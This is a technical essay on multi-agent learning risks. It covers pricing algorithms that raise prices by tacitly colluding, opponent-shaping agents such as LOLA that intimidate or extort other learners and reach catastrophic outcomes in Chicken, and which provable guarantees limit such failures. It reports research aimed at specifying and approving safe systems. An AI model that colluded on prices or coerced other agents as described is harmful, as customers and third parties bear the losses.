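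The original learning took hundreds of thousands of periods. In one typical setting the average was 850,000, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms can do much of the training before release.

People can also disrupt collusion between algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants in an experiment chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm colluded with its own copies, but when people could override it, they repeatedly did so and undercut its prices. In one version, prices started high and then declined. The effect might be larger among firms that know the algorithm is profitable.

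Some of the best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them adopted the software. In a working-paper version, Assad and her co-authors estimated the rise at 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopted. They found no change where only one did, so a pilot at one station would have missed the harm.

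The evidence from American rental housing bears more directly on copies, because many landlords used the same program. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) tested whether rents from 2005 to 2019 fitted better with landlords maximising their own profits or their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better among users of the same software, and they estimate that this coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month on about 4.2 million homes. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two leading programs before one company bought both. They had no access to the programs, so they cannot explain how the coordination arose, and it may have had little to do with agents learning from each other. The software also benefited tenants, because it cut rents faster in the 2008–2010 recession.

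Doane, Froeb and colleagues think the harm may be too small to justify the available remedies. They cite an estimate that common use of software from RealPage, the dominant supplier, raised rents by roughly 1.5 percent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of price-fixing. The US Department of Justice settled its case against RealPage without a court finding that the company had broken the law. Even a small increase across millions of rents adds up to a lot of money, so the approver has to decide whether to limit the loss per customer or the total loss.

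Measuring the loss requires a competitive price to compare against, and that price depends on the sellers' costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes simulations in which an audit missed collusion because it lacked the true costs, and the high prices looked like competitive prices for sellers with higher costs. A single copy can also harm customers when it meets a different algorithm. Brown and MacKay, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show that one firm with a fast algorithm and a fixed long-term rule can push a learning rival into high prices, and that customers can be worse off than under full collusion. A limit on harm to customers therefore has to cover encounters with other algorithms as well as with copies.

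### A specification for one system

Suppose that a company sells a controller for self-driving delivery vans, which decides who goes first when two vehicles meet on a street too narrow for both. Rival delivery firms buy it, each copy keeps learning from its own van's experience, and the approver expects a million such meetings a day. The specification might look like this, with figures chosen for illustration:

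| Matter to settle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Outcomes ruled out | Any collision with a vehicle, person or building; any standoff that blocks the street for more than two minutes |
| Collisions | At most one in 36.5 million meetings, which is ten a year across all vans, and never more than two in a day |
| Standoffs | At most one in 100,000 meetings, which is ten a day |
| Partners | Both rates apply separately to meetings with copies, with other makes and with human drivers |
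| Learning | Counting starts with the first meeting after release, and learning stays switched on during tests |
| Whose losses count | Those of both owners, pedestrians, residents and other road users; faster deliveries do not offset them |

Two vans that played the randomised equilibrium of Chicken would collide 3,650 times as often as the limit allows. Yet they would average only about a hundredth of a point less per meeting than two vans that stayed within the limit, so a developer who tuned the controller on average payoff could easily overlook the difference.

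## How agents that steer each other's learning reach the worst outcome

Opponent shaping began as a way to stop naive learners from defecting against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where it leads to cooperation. In Chicken, where naive learners are fairly safe, an agent that tries to steer the other's learning has reason to drive straight and wait for the other to learn to yield.

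### Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness

The method that started this line of research is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues. A LOLA agent begins with a forecast. It assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take one step:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The look-ahead rate $\eta$ is the size of the step that the agent assumes its opponent will take. The opponent's actual step may differ.

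Next, the agent asks what its own payoff will be after that step. For a small step, a straight-line approximation gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The agent then works out which change in its own strategy $\theta^1$ would raise this quantity fastest. The forecast step $\Delta\theta^2$ itself depends on $\theta^1$, because the opponent learns from playing against $\theta^1$. A change in the agent's strategy therefore affects its payoff directly, and also indirectly through the opponent's next step. Researchers call the calculation of this indirect effect "differentiating through" the opponent's learning step. The resulting update is

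$$\theta^1_{i+1}=\theta^1_i+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

Without the last term, this is the naive learner's rule. The last term, which shapes the opponent's learning, multiplies how much the agent gains when the opponent's strategy changes by how much the agent's own strategy alters the opponent's incentive to change.

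In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly computed gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while naive learners got about −2. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, and the naive learners 21 percent. When Foerster and colleagues had the agents estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA average fell to −1.17.

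An agent's owner also gains by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of the two the opponent uses. Against a naive learner, the switch raised the agent's average score from −1.99 to −1.28. Against a LOLA agent, it raised the average from −1.54 to −1.04. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. It averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than plain LOLA's −1.04, so there was no sign of an arms race towards ever deeper forecasts. Each owner therefore had a selfish reason to use LOLA, and both were better off when both used it.

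### Why the same rule intimidates in Chicken

The shaping term is easy to calculate for a single round of the three games introduced earlier. As before, $q$ is the opponent's probability of taking the milder action, and $p$ is now the learner's own. The two factors in the shaping term are then as follows:

| Game | Learner's gain as $q$ rises | Change in the opponent's slope as $p$ rises | Shaping pushes the learner towards |
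|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 0 | neither action |
| Stag Hunt | 6p + 3 | 6 | stag |
| Chicken | 101 − 100p | −100 | driving straight |

In all three games the learner benefits when its opponent becomes milder, but the games differ in how the learner can bring that about. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it can't, because the opponent gains a point by defecting whatever the learner does. Repetition lets the learner make its cooperation depend on the opponent's last move, which is how LOLA arrives at tit-for-tat. In the Stag Hunt, a learner that hunts stag more often makes stag more attractive to its partner. In Chicken the effect is reversed, so the learner gets the other driver to yield by going straight more often.

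A second effect points the same way. An agent that forecasts its opponent's next step can also respond to the strategy that it expects the opponent to have after that step. Foerster and colleagues left this anticipation out of the original rule, but later versions include it. With both effects, the slope of a shaping agent's payoff in Chicken is

$$(99-100q)\;-\;100\eta\,(99-100p)\;-\;100\eta\,(101-100p),$$

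where the three parts come from naive learning, anticipation and shaping.

Suppose that two copies are already driving straight at each other in every round, so that $p=q=0$. The naive part is then +99, an overwhelming reason to become more cautious. But the other two parts come to $-20{,}000\eta$, and they outweigh it as soon as the look-ahead rate exceeds about 0.005. From then on, each copy calculates that it should keep going because the other is about to give way. Anticipation alone is enough to produce this above a rate of 0.01, at which the forecast has the opponent yielding 99 percent of the time after its next step. (These thresholds hold for agents that adjust their probabilities directly. Many experiments have the agents adjust an unbounded number and convert it into a probability, so their look-ahead rates are on a different scale.)

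### The Tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, devised a game in which the whole process can be followed with school algebra. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly if the forces cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each wants to make its own loss small:

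$$L^1=(x+y)^2-2x,\qquad L^2=(x+y)^2-2y.$$

The slope of $L^1$ with respect to $x$ is $2(x+y)-2$, and the slope of $L^2$ with respect to $y$ is the same, so two naive riders stop adjusting when $x+y=1$. Their losses there are $1-2x$ and $1-2y$, which add up to zero.

Now let both riders use exact LOLA, the version that skips the straight-line approximation and differentiates the agent's loss at the forecast point. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will move from $y$ to

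$$\hat y = y-0.1\,[2(x+y)-2]=y-0.2\,(x+y-1).$$

The total force that rider 1 expects is therefore $x+\hat y = 0.8(x+y)+0.2$, and the loss that it tries to reduce is

$$[\,0.8(x+y)+0.2\,]^2-2x.$$

Setting the slope with respect to $x$ to zero gives

$$1.6\,[\,0.8(x+y)+0.2\,]-2=0,$$

and hence $x+y=1.68/1.28=1.3125$. Rider 2 reaches the same condition by the same route. The average of the two losses is $(x+y)^2-(x+y)$, which comes to about 0.41, compared with 0 for two naive learners.

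At the naive resting point, a shaping rider reasons that if it pushes one unit harder, the other will ease off by 0.2 units. The strain on the bicycle would then grow by only 0.8 units, while the benefit of pedalling forwards would grow by the full amount, so pushing harder seems worthwhile. The other rider reasons the same way, and both push harder until the strain is so large that pushing further wouldn't be worthwhile even if the other eased off as predicted. At that point each still predicts that the other is about to ease off by 0.0625 units, but neither ever does, and neither corrects its forecast. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant", and the term is still used for agents that act as if the other will adapt to them while they need not adapt in return.

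For a general look-ahead rate $\eta$, the same steps lead to the formula that Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gives for the resting point:

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\eta+4\eta^2}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

| Look-ahead rate | Resting value of $x+y$ | Average loss per rider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | 2.35 |
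| 0.3 | 4.75 | 17.8 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 420 |

The losses grow without limit as the rate approaches 0.5. The straight-line version of LOLA does slightly worse at a rate of 0.1. Letcher and colleagues derived a resting point of 4/3 and an average loss of 4/9 for it, and 300 simulated runs gave the same results. A very small rate makes the damage negligible, but they object that learning then becomes very slow, because in their set-up the rate also sets the size of the agent's own steps.

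Against a naive rider, by contrast, arrogance helps the LOLA rider. The naive rider eases off whenever $x+y$ is above 1, while the LOLA rider pushes harder whenever it is below 1.3125. If both use a step size of 0.1, the total settles at about 1.12. From then on, the LOLA rider pushes 0.024 units harder at each step and the naive rider eases off by the same amount, so the LOLA rider's loss falls by about 0.05 per step for as long as the game continues. A developer who tested LOLA only against naive learners would therefore see nothing wrong with it.

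### Is the false forecast to blame?

An obvious possible explanation is that each LOLA agent assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *COLA* with agents that correctly predict each other's steps even when both are shaping each other's learning. The Tandem riders still failed to settle at $x+y=1$. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, one pair of such learning rules from the paper settles at $x+y\approx1.17$, with an average loss of 0.20 per rider.

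Correct forecasts therefore roughly halve the damage in this case but do not remove it. At the new resting point, each rider correctly predicts that the other will stay put. But each also calculates that if it eased off, the other would push harder, so both keep pushing too hard. The damage comes from each rider's attempt to influence the other's learning.

### Shaping as an approximation of leadership

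Levi and colleagues offer a general account of why so many shaping methods share this weakness. It is based on the Stackelberg strategy, an idea from economic models in which a leading firm moves first and a follower responds. The leader picks the strategy that is best for it, given that the follower will see it and reply as well as possible. With $R^x$ and $R^y$ for the two players' rewards,

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y R^y(x,y),\qquad x^*=\arg\max_x R^x\bigl(x,\,y^*(x)\bigr).$$

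The first expression is the follower's best response to $x$, and the second is the leader's choice. The definition allows both players to choose as leaders, in which case neither follows.

Computing best responses exactly is impractical when strategies have many parameters, so a learning agent has to approximate. Levi and colleagues show that several known methods result from different ways of doing this. In each of them the agent improves its own strategy by a single gradient step:

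$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\,\frac{d}{dx}R^x(x_t,\hat y),\qquad \hat y=y_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial y}R^y(x_t,y_t).$$

Here $\hat y$, the result of one naive learning step by the opponent, replaces the best response. If the agent treats $\hat y$ as a fixed number when it computes its gradient, the rule is LookAhead, an older method by Zhang and Lesser that anticipates the opponent but does not try to steer it. If the agent includes the effect of its own strategy on $\hat y$, the rule is exact LOLA. Adding the straight-line approximation to exact LOLA gives the original LOLA, and replacing the single opponent step with many gives the Good Shepherd.

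| Method | Stand-in for the opponent's best response | Counts its own influence on that response? |
|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | One naive step | No |
| LOLA | One naive step, with a straight-line approximation of the payoff | Yes |
| Exact LOLA | One naive step | Yes |
| Good Shepherd | Many naive steps | Yes |

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) wanted to design institutions, such as rules for sharing out a common fund, that guide the people who learn to live under them. In their two-player games, the institution keeps its strategy fixed while a randomly initialised participant takes 50 naive learning steps. The institution then adjusts its strategy to increase its total return over all 50 steps, and the cycle repeats 10,000 times with new participants. Because early steps count as much as late ones, the result is not quite a Stackelberg strategy, which considers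 only the participant's final response. The institution assumes that the other player will adapt to it, which is true of the participants in these experiments. An approver also has to ask what happens when two agents that both make this assumption meet.

In the Tandem game, the approximation becomes exact at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, where the predicted step takes the other rider to its best response, $\hat y=1-x$. A rider who believes the total will always return to 1 expects a loss of $1-2x$, which keeps falling as $x$ grows, so the resting point goes to infinity at this look-ahead rate.

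LookAhead fits the account less well. In the Tandem game, two LookAhead riders settle at $x+y=1$ for any rate below 0.5, as naive learners do, because neither one's update relies on making the other retreat. Methods labeled "approximate Stackelberg strategy" therefore behave quite differently with their own copies, so an approver shouldn't accept or reject an algorithm on the label alone.

### Non-coincidental games and the price of arrogance

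Two leaders do no harm if they prefer the same outcome. In the Stag Hunt, a leader hunts stag and expects the other player to follow. If both do this, each gets 10, the best outcome in the game. Levi and colleagues call a game *non-coincidental* if the two players' Stackelberg strategies do not form a Nash equilibrium.

Chicken is the clearest example. A driver who commits to going straight earns +1, because the other driver's best response is to chicken out. A driver who commits to chickening out gets −1, because the other then goes straight. Each driver's Stackelberg strategy is therefore to go straight, expecting +1. When both do so, they collide and each receives −100. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either driver would have done better by chickening out.

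The shortfall between what a player expects as leader and what it gets when both lead is the *arrogance penalty*:

$$R^x\bigl(x^*,y^*(x^*)\bigr)-R^x(x^*,y^*),$$

where $y^*(x^*)$ is the other player's best response and $y^*$ is the other player's own Stackelberg strategy. In Chicken it is $1-(-100)=101$. Levi and colleagues introduced the penalty as a unit for putting different players' rewards on one scale, but it also works as a warning sign that an approver can compute from a payoff table before any agent has been trained. The values below follow from the games in their paper:

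| Game | Leader expects | Leader gets when both lead | Arrogance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tandem, forces between −2 and 3 | 5 | −30 | 35 |
| Chicken | 1 | −100 | 101 |
| Impossible Market | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. If each insists on their own favourite, both go alone. The Impossible Market is an artificial game with no Nash equilibrium. It is non-coincidental, but both players do better than they expected when both lead, so a non-coincidental game is not necessarily dangerous.

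The penalty can also be zero when the outcome is bad. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, it is zero because a leader expects mutual defection and gets it. The penalty measures how much both players lose when each assumes the other will give in, not how likely a particular learning algorithm is to make that assumption.

### The collision in simulation

Levi and colleagues tested whether learning agents end up in the collision by running exact LOLA in the severe version of Chicken. They set the agent's own step size to 0.1 and its look-ahead rate to 25, and averaged the results over 100 trials. Against a naive learner, the agent drove straight and the naive learner yielded, which gave the agent the best possible payoff, +1. In self-play with the same settings, both agents drove straight and reached the catastrophic outcome.

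A simplified model reproduces both results. In this model, agents adjust their probabilities directly and no forecast can exceed 100 percent. If an agent currently yields half the time, it calculates that its opponent's probability of yielding will rise by $25\times(99-50)=1{,}225$. Because the forecast is capped at 1, the agent predicts that the opponent will certainly yield. Yielding would then score 0 and driving straight would score 1, so the agent lowers its own probability of yielding by 0.1 per step. Within five steps, that probability reaches 0.

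A naive opponent responds by giving way, which confirms the forecast, but a copy makes the same forecast and speeds up too. Even once the two collide in every round, each still predicts that the other will yield next time, because a naive learner with a step size of 25 would. The copy's actual step size is 0.1, so the assumed step is 250 times too large, and the copy's actual steps move it away from yielding.

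Other experiments show that the crash depends on the look-ahead rate and the version of LOLA. Willi and colleagues used the same payoffs with a look-ahead rate of 0.5, and exact LOLA agents swerved while the straight-line version crashed. Chicken was the only game in which they found the two versions behaving differently. Hutter used milder payoffs, from 40 for driving straight past a yielding opponent down to −30 for a collision, and let each agent predict the other's move before choosing its own. He kept the agents' own step size at 1 and varied the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to 100. At low rates, one agent learned to yield and the other to go straight. At intermediate rates, two exact LOLA agents most often both yielded. At high rates, collisions became common between straight-line agents but not between exact ones.

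These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that exact LOLA crashes in Chicken. One possible explanation is that the runs differed in the gap between the assumed step and the real one. In the runs by Levi and colleagues, agents assumed that their opponent moved 250 times as far per step as they did. In Hutter's runs the ratio never exceeded 100, and Willi and colleagues used the same number for both. No experiment here varies only this ratio, so the explanation remains a guess. An approval should cover a specific version with specific settings, because a safe result at one look-ahead rate is weak evidence of safety at another, and replacing an exact calculation with an approximation can make two drivers crash where they would have yielded.

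When Hutter paired agents with unequal look-ahead rates of 1 and 3, one of them could get the other to yield almost every time. He compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which wins only if the other driver can still steer.

### What the account leaves out

Levi and colleagues exclude two cases from their explanation of the crash. One is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which Letcher and colleagues designed to keep LOLA's benefits without its arrogance. The exclusion is a little awkward, because Levi and colleagues earlier derive SOS as a mixture of LOLA and LookAhead and count it as an approximate Stackelberg strategy. It also doesn't mean that SOS is safe. Hutter found that SOS agents crashed in Chicken when they used the straight-line approximation and a high enough look-ahead rate, as did Willi and colleagues.

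The other case is two Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) agents training against each other. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) designed M-FOS without a built-in forecast of how the opponent learns, so anything an agent learns about this comes from experience. A neural network takes both players' latest strategies as input and chooses the agent's next one. Each complete play of the underlying game counts as a single move in a larger game, and the network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over, for example, 100 such moves.

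What M-FOS learns depends on the opponents it trains against. Against naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned extortion, a strategy under which the opponent does best by cooperating but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. This fits the Stackelberg account, since the opponent behaves like a follower. When M-FOS agents train against each other, neither has a reliable follower, and each can resist the other's attempts to lead. Lu and colleagues report socially optimal outcomes in this case. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an equilibrium similar to tit-for-tat, and *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) summarises the contrast as exploitation of naive learners and reciprocity between M-FOS agents.

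The good outcome depended on the training opponents as well as the learning rule. Lu and colleagues point out that two M-FOS agents in the larger game are again independent learners, whose results are unstable and depend heavily on where they start. They therefore began training against only naive learners and gradually replaced these with M-FOS agents. An agent trained only against naive learners is also called M-FOS, but it has learned to expect followers. The results for agents trained against each other don't show what happens when two of those extortioners meet, so an approver needs to know which opponents an M-FOS agent trained against.

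## Which guarantees to require of the algorithm

Whether two shaping agents crash can depend on the look-ahead rate, an approximation in the update rule, or the opponents they trained against, and nobody can test every combination. A mathematical proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, so an approver has good reason to ask the developer for one. Researchers have proposed several properties that a learning algorithm could be proven to have. Most concern average payoffs over many rounds, and they differ widely in how many collisions they permit.

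### What the properties demand

A common minimum requirement is convergence in self-play, which means that when all players run the algorithm, their strategies approach a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In *AWESOME*, Conitzer and Sandholm also require the algorithm to learn to play optimally against stationary opponents, whose strategies do not change. Convergence rules out permanent collision in Chicken, because a collision is not an equilibrium, but it allows mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hare hunting in the Stag Hunt, which are equilibria. It also sets no limit on what happens before the strategies settle.

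Targeted optimality extends the demand about stationary opponents. The developer names a target class $C$, and against every member $B$ of that class the algorithm $A$ must earn nearly as much as the best possible response to $B$:

$$U(A,B)\ \ge\ \max_{A'}U(A',B)-\mu\quad\text{for every }B\in C,$$

where $\mu$ is a small margin. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, widened the class to opponents whose next move depends only on the last $h$ rounds. Tit-for-tat is one of these, with $h=1$. Constant defection is the best response to any stationary opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but against tit-for-tat it earns about −2 per round, while steady cooperation earns −1.

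Some opponents with short memories are still impossible to learn about safely. A "grim" player cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects forever. A learner has to defect to tell a grim player from one who always cooperates, and that defection permanently ends the grim player's cooperation. Chakraborty and Stone therefore exclude such unforgiving opponents from the target class in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*.

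In Chicken, targeted optimality can require collisions. The best response to a driver who yields in 99.5 percent of rounds is to drive straight, so an algorithm that plays close to the best response must drive straight almost every time and crash in about one of every 200 rounds.

The maximin floor requires the agent's average payoff to come within a small margin of its maximin value, whatever the opponent does. Researchers in this field call it "safety", which is misleading because the floor permits many crashes.

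For self-play, Powers and Shoham ask that copies earn nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. This rules out hare hunting in the Stag Hunt. In Chicken it adds nothing to the maximin floor. A driver who yields while the other goes straight gets −1, and no other equilibrium is better for both drivers, so −1 is enough for each copy. DiGiovanni and Zell distinguish a stricter version that uses equilibria of the repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the stricter version rules out permanent mutual defection.

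Other properties use regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of some benchmark. For external regret, the benchmark is the best single action against the moves the opponent actually made. An agent has no external regret if its average shortfall goes to zero over time. This measure ignores how the opponent would have reacted to different play, so constant defection against tit-for-tat counts as having no regret. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) defines an adaptive regret that takes these reactions into account. DiGiovanni and Zell point out that this kind of regret is very hard to analyse in self-play, because the best response to one's own learning algorithm depends on the entire history.

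Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, use a fixed benchmark instead. Their egalitarian bargain makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values as large as possible, and breaks ties in favour of the larger gain. If the bargain gives player $i$ an average of $E_i$, and the player receives $r_{i,t}$ in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

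$$R_T=\max_{i\in\{1,2\}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(E_i-r_{i,t}\right).$$

In Chicken, the bargain gives each driver a payoff of 0, which they can get by both yielding or by taking turns to go first. This result depends on how the payoffs are scaled. If the approver counts one owner's points double, then under the bargain, in a third of the rounds, the other owner's car drives straight while its partner yields.

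A learning equilibrium is a set of algorithms from which no user gains by switching alone. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, require this for every game in a given set, once enough rounds have passed. This property does not guarantee a good outcome. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two algorithms that always defect satisfy it, because neither user gains by switching alone.

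### How many collisions each guarantee permits

In the severe version of Chicken, as noted earlier, a driver can meet the maximin floor and still crash in almost 2 percent of rounds. The payoff table gives a similar ceiling for each of the other guarantees:

| Guarantee, met exactly in the long run | Highest crash rate it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximin floor for one agent, any opponent | About 1 in 50 |
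| Maximin floor for both copies | 1 in 100 |
| No external regret for one agent, any opponent | 1 in 100 |
| No external regret for both copies | 1 in 199 |
| Convergence to a Nash equilibrium in self-play | 1 in 10,000 |
| Egalitarian bargain in self-play | 0 |

The ceilings for external regret come from comparing the agent's play with always yielding. Yielding would have saved the agent 99 points in each collision and lost it one point in each round that it won. An agent with no regret must therefore have at least 99 wins for every collision. If neither copy has regret, each has at least 99 wins per collision, in different rounds. With the collision itself, that makes at least 199 rounds per collision.

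The specification for delivery vans allowed one collision in 36.5 million meetings. Only the egalitarian bargain meets that limit, and it does so only in the long run.

Averages also let an agent's early gains offset its later losses. Suppose that a driver wins a point in each of its first 10,000 rounds and then meets an opponent that never yields. The driver can crash 202 times in a row before its average falls below −1, so a monitor that checked only the average would not intervene until the 203rd crash.

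An approver can use a bound on regret against the egalitarian bargain to bound the number of collisions. Only collisions lower the drivers' combined payoff, by 200 points each, so the larger of their two regrets is at least 100 times the number of collisions. Tossou and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $(\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1. If we rescale this bound to Chicken and set its constant factor to 1 for illustration, it allows about 24,000 collisions in the first million rounds. The allowed collision rate falls as play continues, but takes more than $10^{24}$ rounds to reach the limit for the vans.

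A more direct approach is to apply the maximin idea to the catastrophe itself and look for the strategy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi_1}\max_{\pi_2}\ \Pr(\text{catastrophe}\mid \pi_1,\pi_2).$$

In Chicken, this strategy is to yield every time. An approver can require the algorithm to fall back on it as soon as a situation looks dangerous, without waiting for a low average. The separate limit on standoffs still applies.

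### Hypotheses, opponent models and a fallback

Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME was the first algorithm with a proof of both convergence in self-play and optimal play against stationary opponents in all finite repeated games. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium", and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Every copy computes the same equilibrium in advance and starts by playing its part.
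2. After each block of rounds, the copy compares the frequencies of all players' actions, including its own, with the equilibrium. If they are close enough, it keeps the hypothesis that everyone is playing the equilibrium.
3. If it rejects that hypothesis, it picks an action at random and plays it for a whole block. After that, it switches whenever another action would do significantly better, provided the players' frequencies stay roughly the same from block to block.
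4. If the frequencies change too much, it also rejects the hypothesis that the players are stationary. It then forgets everything that it has learned and returns to the equilibrium.

The blocks grow longer and the tests stricter as play continues, so that copies become less likely to reject the equilibrium because of chance variation. Each copy also tests its own actions, so that it restarts at the same time as the others.

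In Chicken, the choice of equilibrium matters. If the copies compute the randomised equilibrium, chance variation in their play can make them reject it early on. Each then picks an action at random. If both pick driving straight, which has a one-in-four chance when the two actions are equally likely, they collide in every round of the next block. Both then switch to yielding, detect the change, and restart. If the copies instead compute an equilibrium that assigns one driver to go straight and the other to yield, their play matches it exactly and they never reject it. An approver could reasonably require this version, but the copies then need a reliable way to agree on who has which role.

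Chakraborty and Stone's CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety) guarantees a minimum payoff against opponents that keep changing, which AWESOME does not. Copies of CMLeS identify each other through a sequence of moves and then converge to an equilibrium. Against any other opponent, the algorithm builds a model for each memory length up to a known maximum. It selects the shortest memory length after which longer ones don't improve prediction, then uses reinforcement learning to find a response. In the journal version, Chakraborty and Stone describe CMLeS as the first algorithm to combine convergence in self-play, near-optimal play against opponents with bounded memory, and a maximin payoff guarantee.

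In a corrected version of the original conference paper, Chakraborty and Stone explain that the algorithm did not guarantee the floor, because it could settle on a bounded-memory model of an arbitrary opponent and earn less than its maximin value. They added periodic checks of the average payoff. If the average is too low, the agent plays its maximin strategy until the average is close to the floor again. This can be slow, because if the maximin strategy earns exactly the maximin value, halving the shortfall takes as many rounds as the agent has already played.

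Learning about opponents can also be expensive. The proof that CMLeS identifies the right memory length assumes that the agent has seen each feasible recent history at least

$$\frac{8}{\psi^2}\ln\frac{4}{\rho}$$

times, where $\rho$ is a small error probability and $\psi$ measures how much worse a model with too short a memory predicts. With $\psi=0.25$, a value from one of Chakraborty and Stone's examples, and $\rho=0.01$, this comes to 767 times. Against a Chicken opponent that remembers one round and sometimes drives straight, one of the four histories is a collision, so the condition includes 767 crashes. The agent may well identify the memory length sooner, but the guarantee does not depend on avoiding these crashes.

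The number of histories also grows exponentially with the opponent's memory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents* offers some relief: *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that the best response to an opponent that looks back $h$ rounds never needs to look back further than $h$ rounds itself. The search is therefore finite, but it can still be enormous. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) proves that in the worst case any algorithm's regret is at least of order

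$$\frac{1}{h}\sqrt{(ab)^{h-1}\,T},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of actions available to the learner and its opponent. With two and three actions, going from five rounds of memory to ten makes this about 44 times larger.

Powers and Shoham's Manipulator combines targeted optimality and the maximin floor with a stronger goal in self-play. It first proposes an outcome that gives both players more than their maximin values. If the other player deviates, Manipulator holds that player to its maximin value until the player complies. If the proposal fails, Manipulator can switch to a best response to an opponent with bounded memory, and it plays the maximin strategy whenever its average payoff falls too low.

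In Chicken, a driver holds another down to −1 by driving straight, so this form of enforcement is dangerous against a driver who doesn't give in. Powers and Shoham found that Manipulator had the highest payoff in self-play of all the algorithms they tested. But they ran 200,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over only the last 20,000, so the scores leave out any losses in the first 180,000.

### How copies reach an efficient outcome

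The S-Algorithm by Crandall and Goodrich is simpler and doesn't require agents to know each other's payoffs. According to DiGiovanni and Zell, each agent starts with a high aspiration level and moves it towards the reward it receives each round. If the reward was at least as high as the aspiration, the agent repeats its action, and otherwise it tries one at random. As the aspirations fall, the first outcomes that satisfy everyone are close to Pareto efficient, and the agents stay at such an outcome once they find it. The proof requires aspirations to fall slowly enough to give the agents many chances to find one.

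In Chicken, slower adjustment leads to more collisions. Suppose both drivers begin with an aspiration of 1 and move it 0.1 percent of the way towards each reward. A collision lowers each aspiration by about 0.1. Both drivers can be satisfied at once only after their aspirations have fallen to 0, which takes about ten collisions. After a few more collisions, they will probably settle on both yielding. At a tenth of the adjustment rate, their aspirations would take about 100 collisions to reach 0. The algorithm guarantees neither targeted optimality nor the maximin floor.

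The algorithm by Tossou and colleagues, which DiGiovanni and Zell call UCRG, aims for the egalitarian bargain when the payoffs are initially unknown. It keeps a range of plausible values for each payoff and calculates the bargain from the highest ones. The bargain is a mix of at most two combinations of actions, and the copies coordinate by playing whichever combination they have played less often than the mix requires. They recalculate the mix as they observe more payoffs. Because they assume the highest plausible payoffs, they tend to try combinations they know little about, so two copies that begin with no information about Chicken can be expected to crash in order to learn the payoffs of a crash.

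Tossou and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on regret of order $T^{2/3}$ in every game of this kind. A tiny error in the estimated payoffs can change which outcome looks like the egalitarian bargain, and one player may do far worse if the agents choose the wrong one. An approver who wants a much lower limit on early losses therefore has to give the agents more information in advance.

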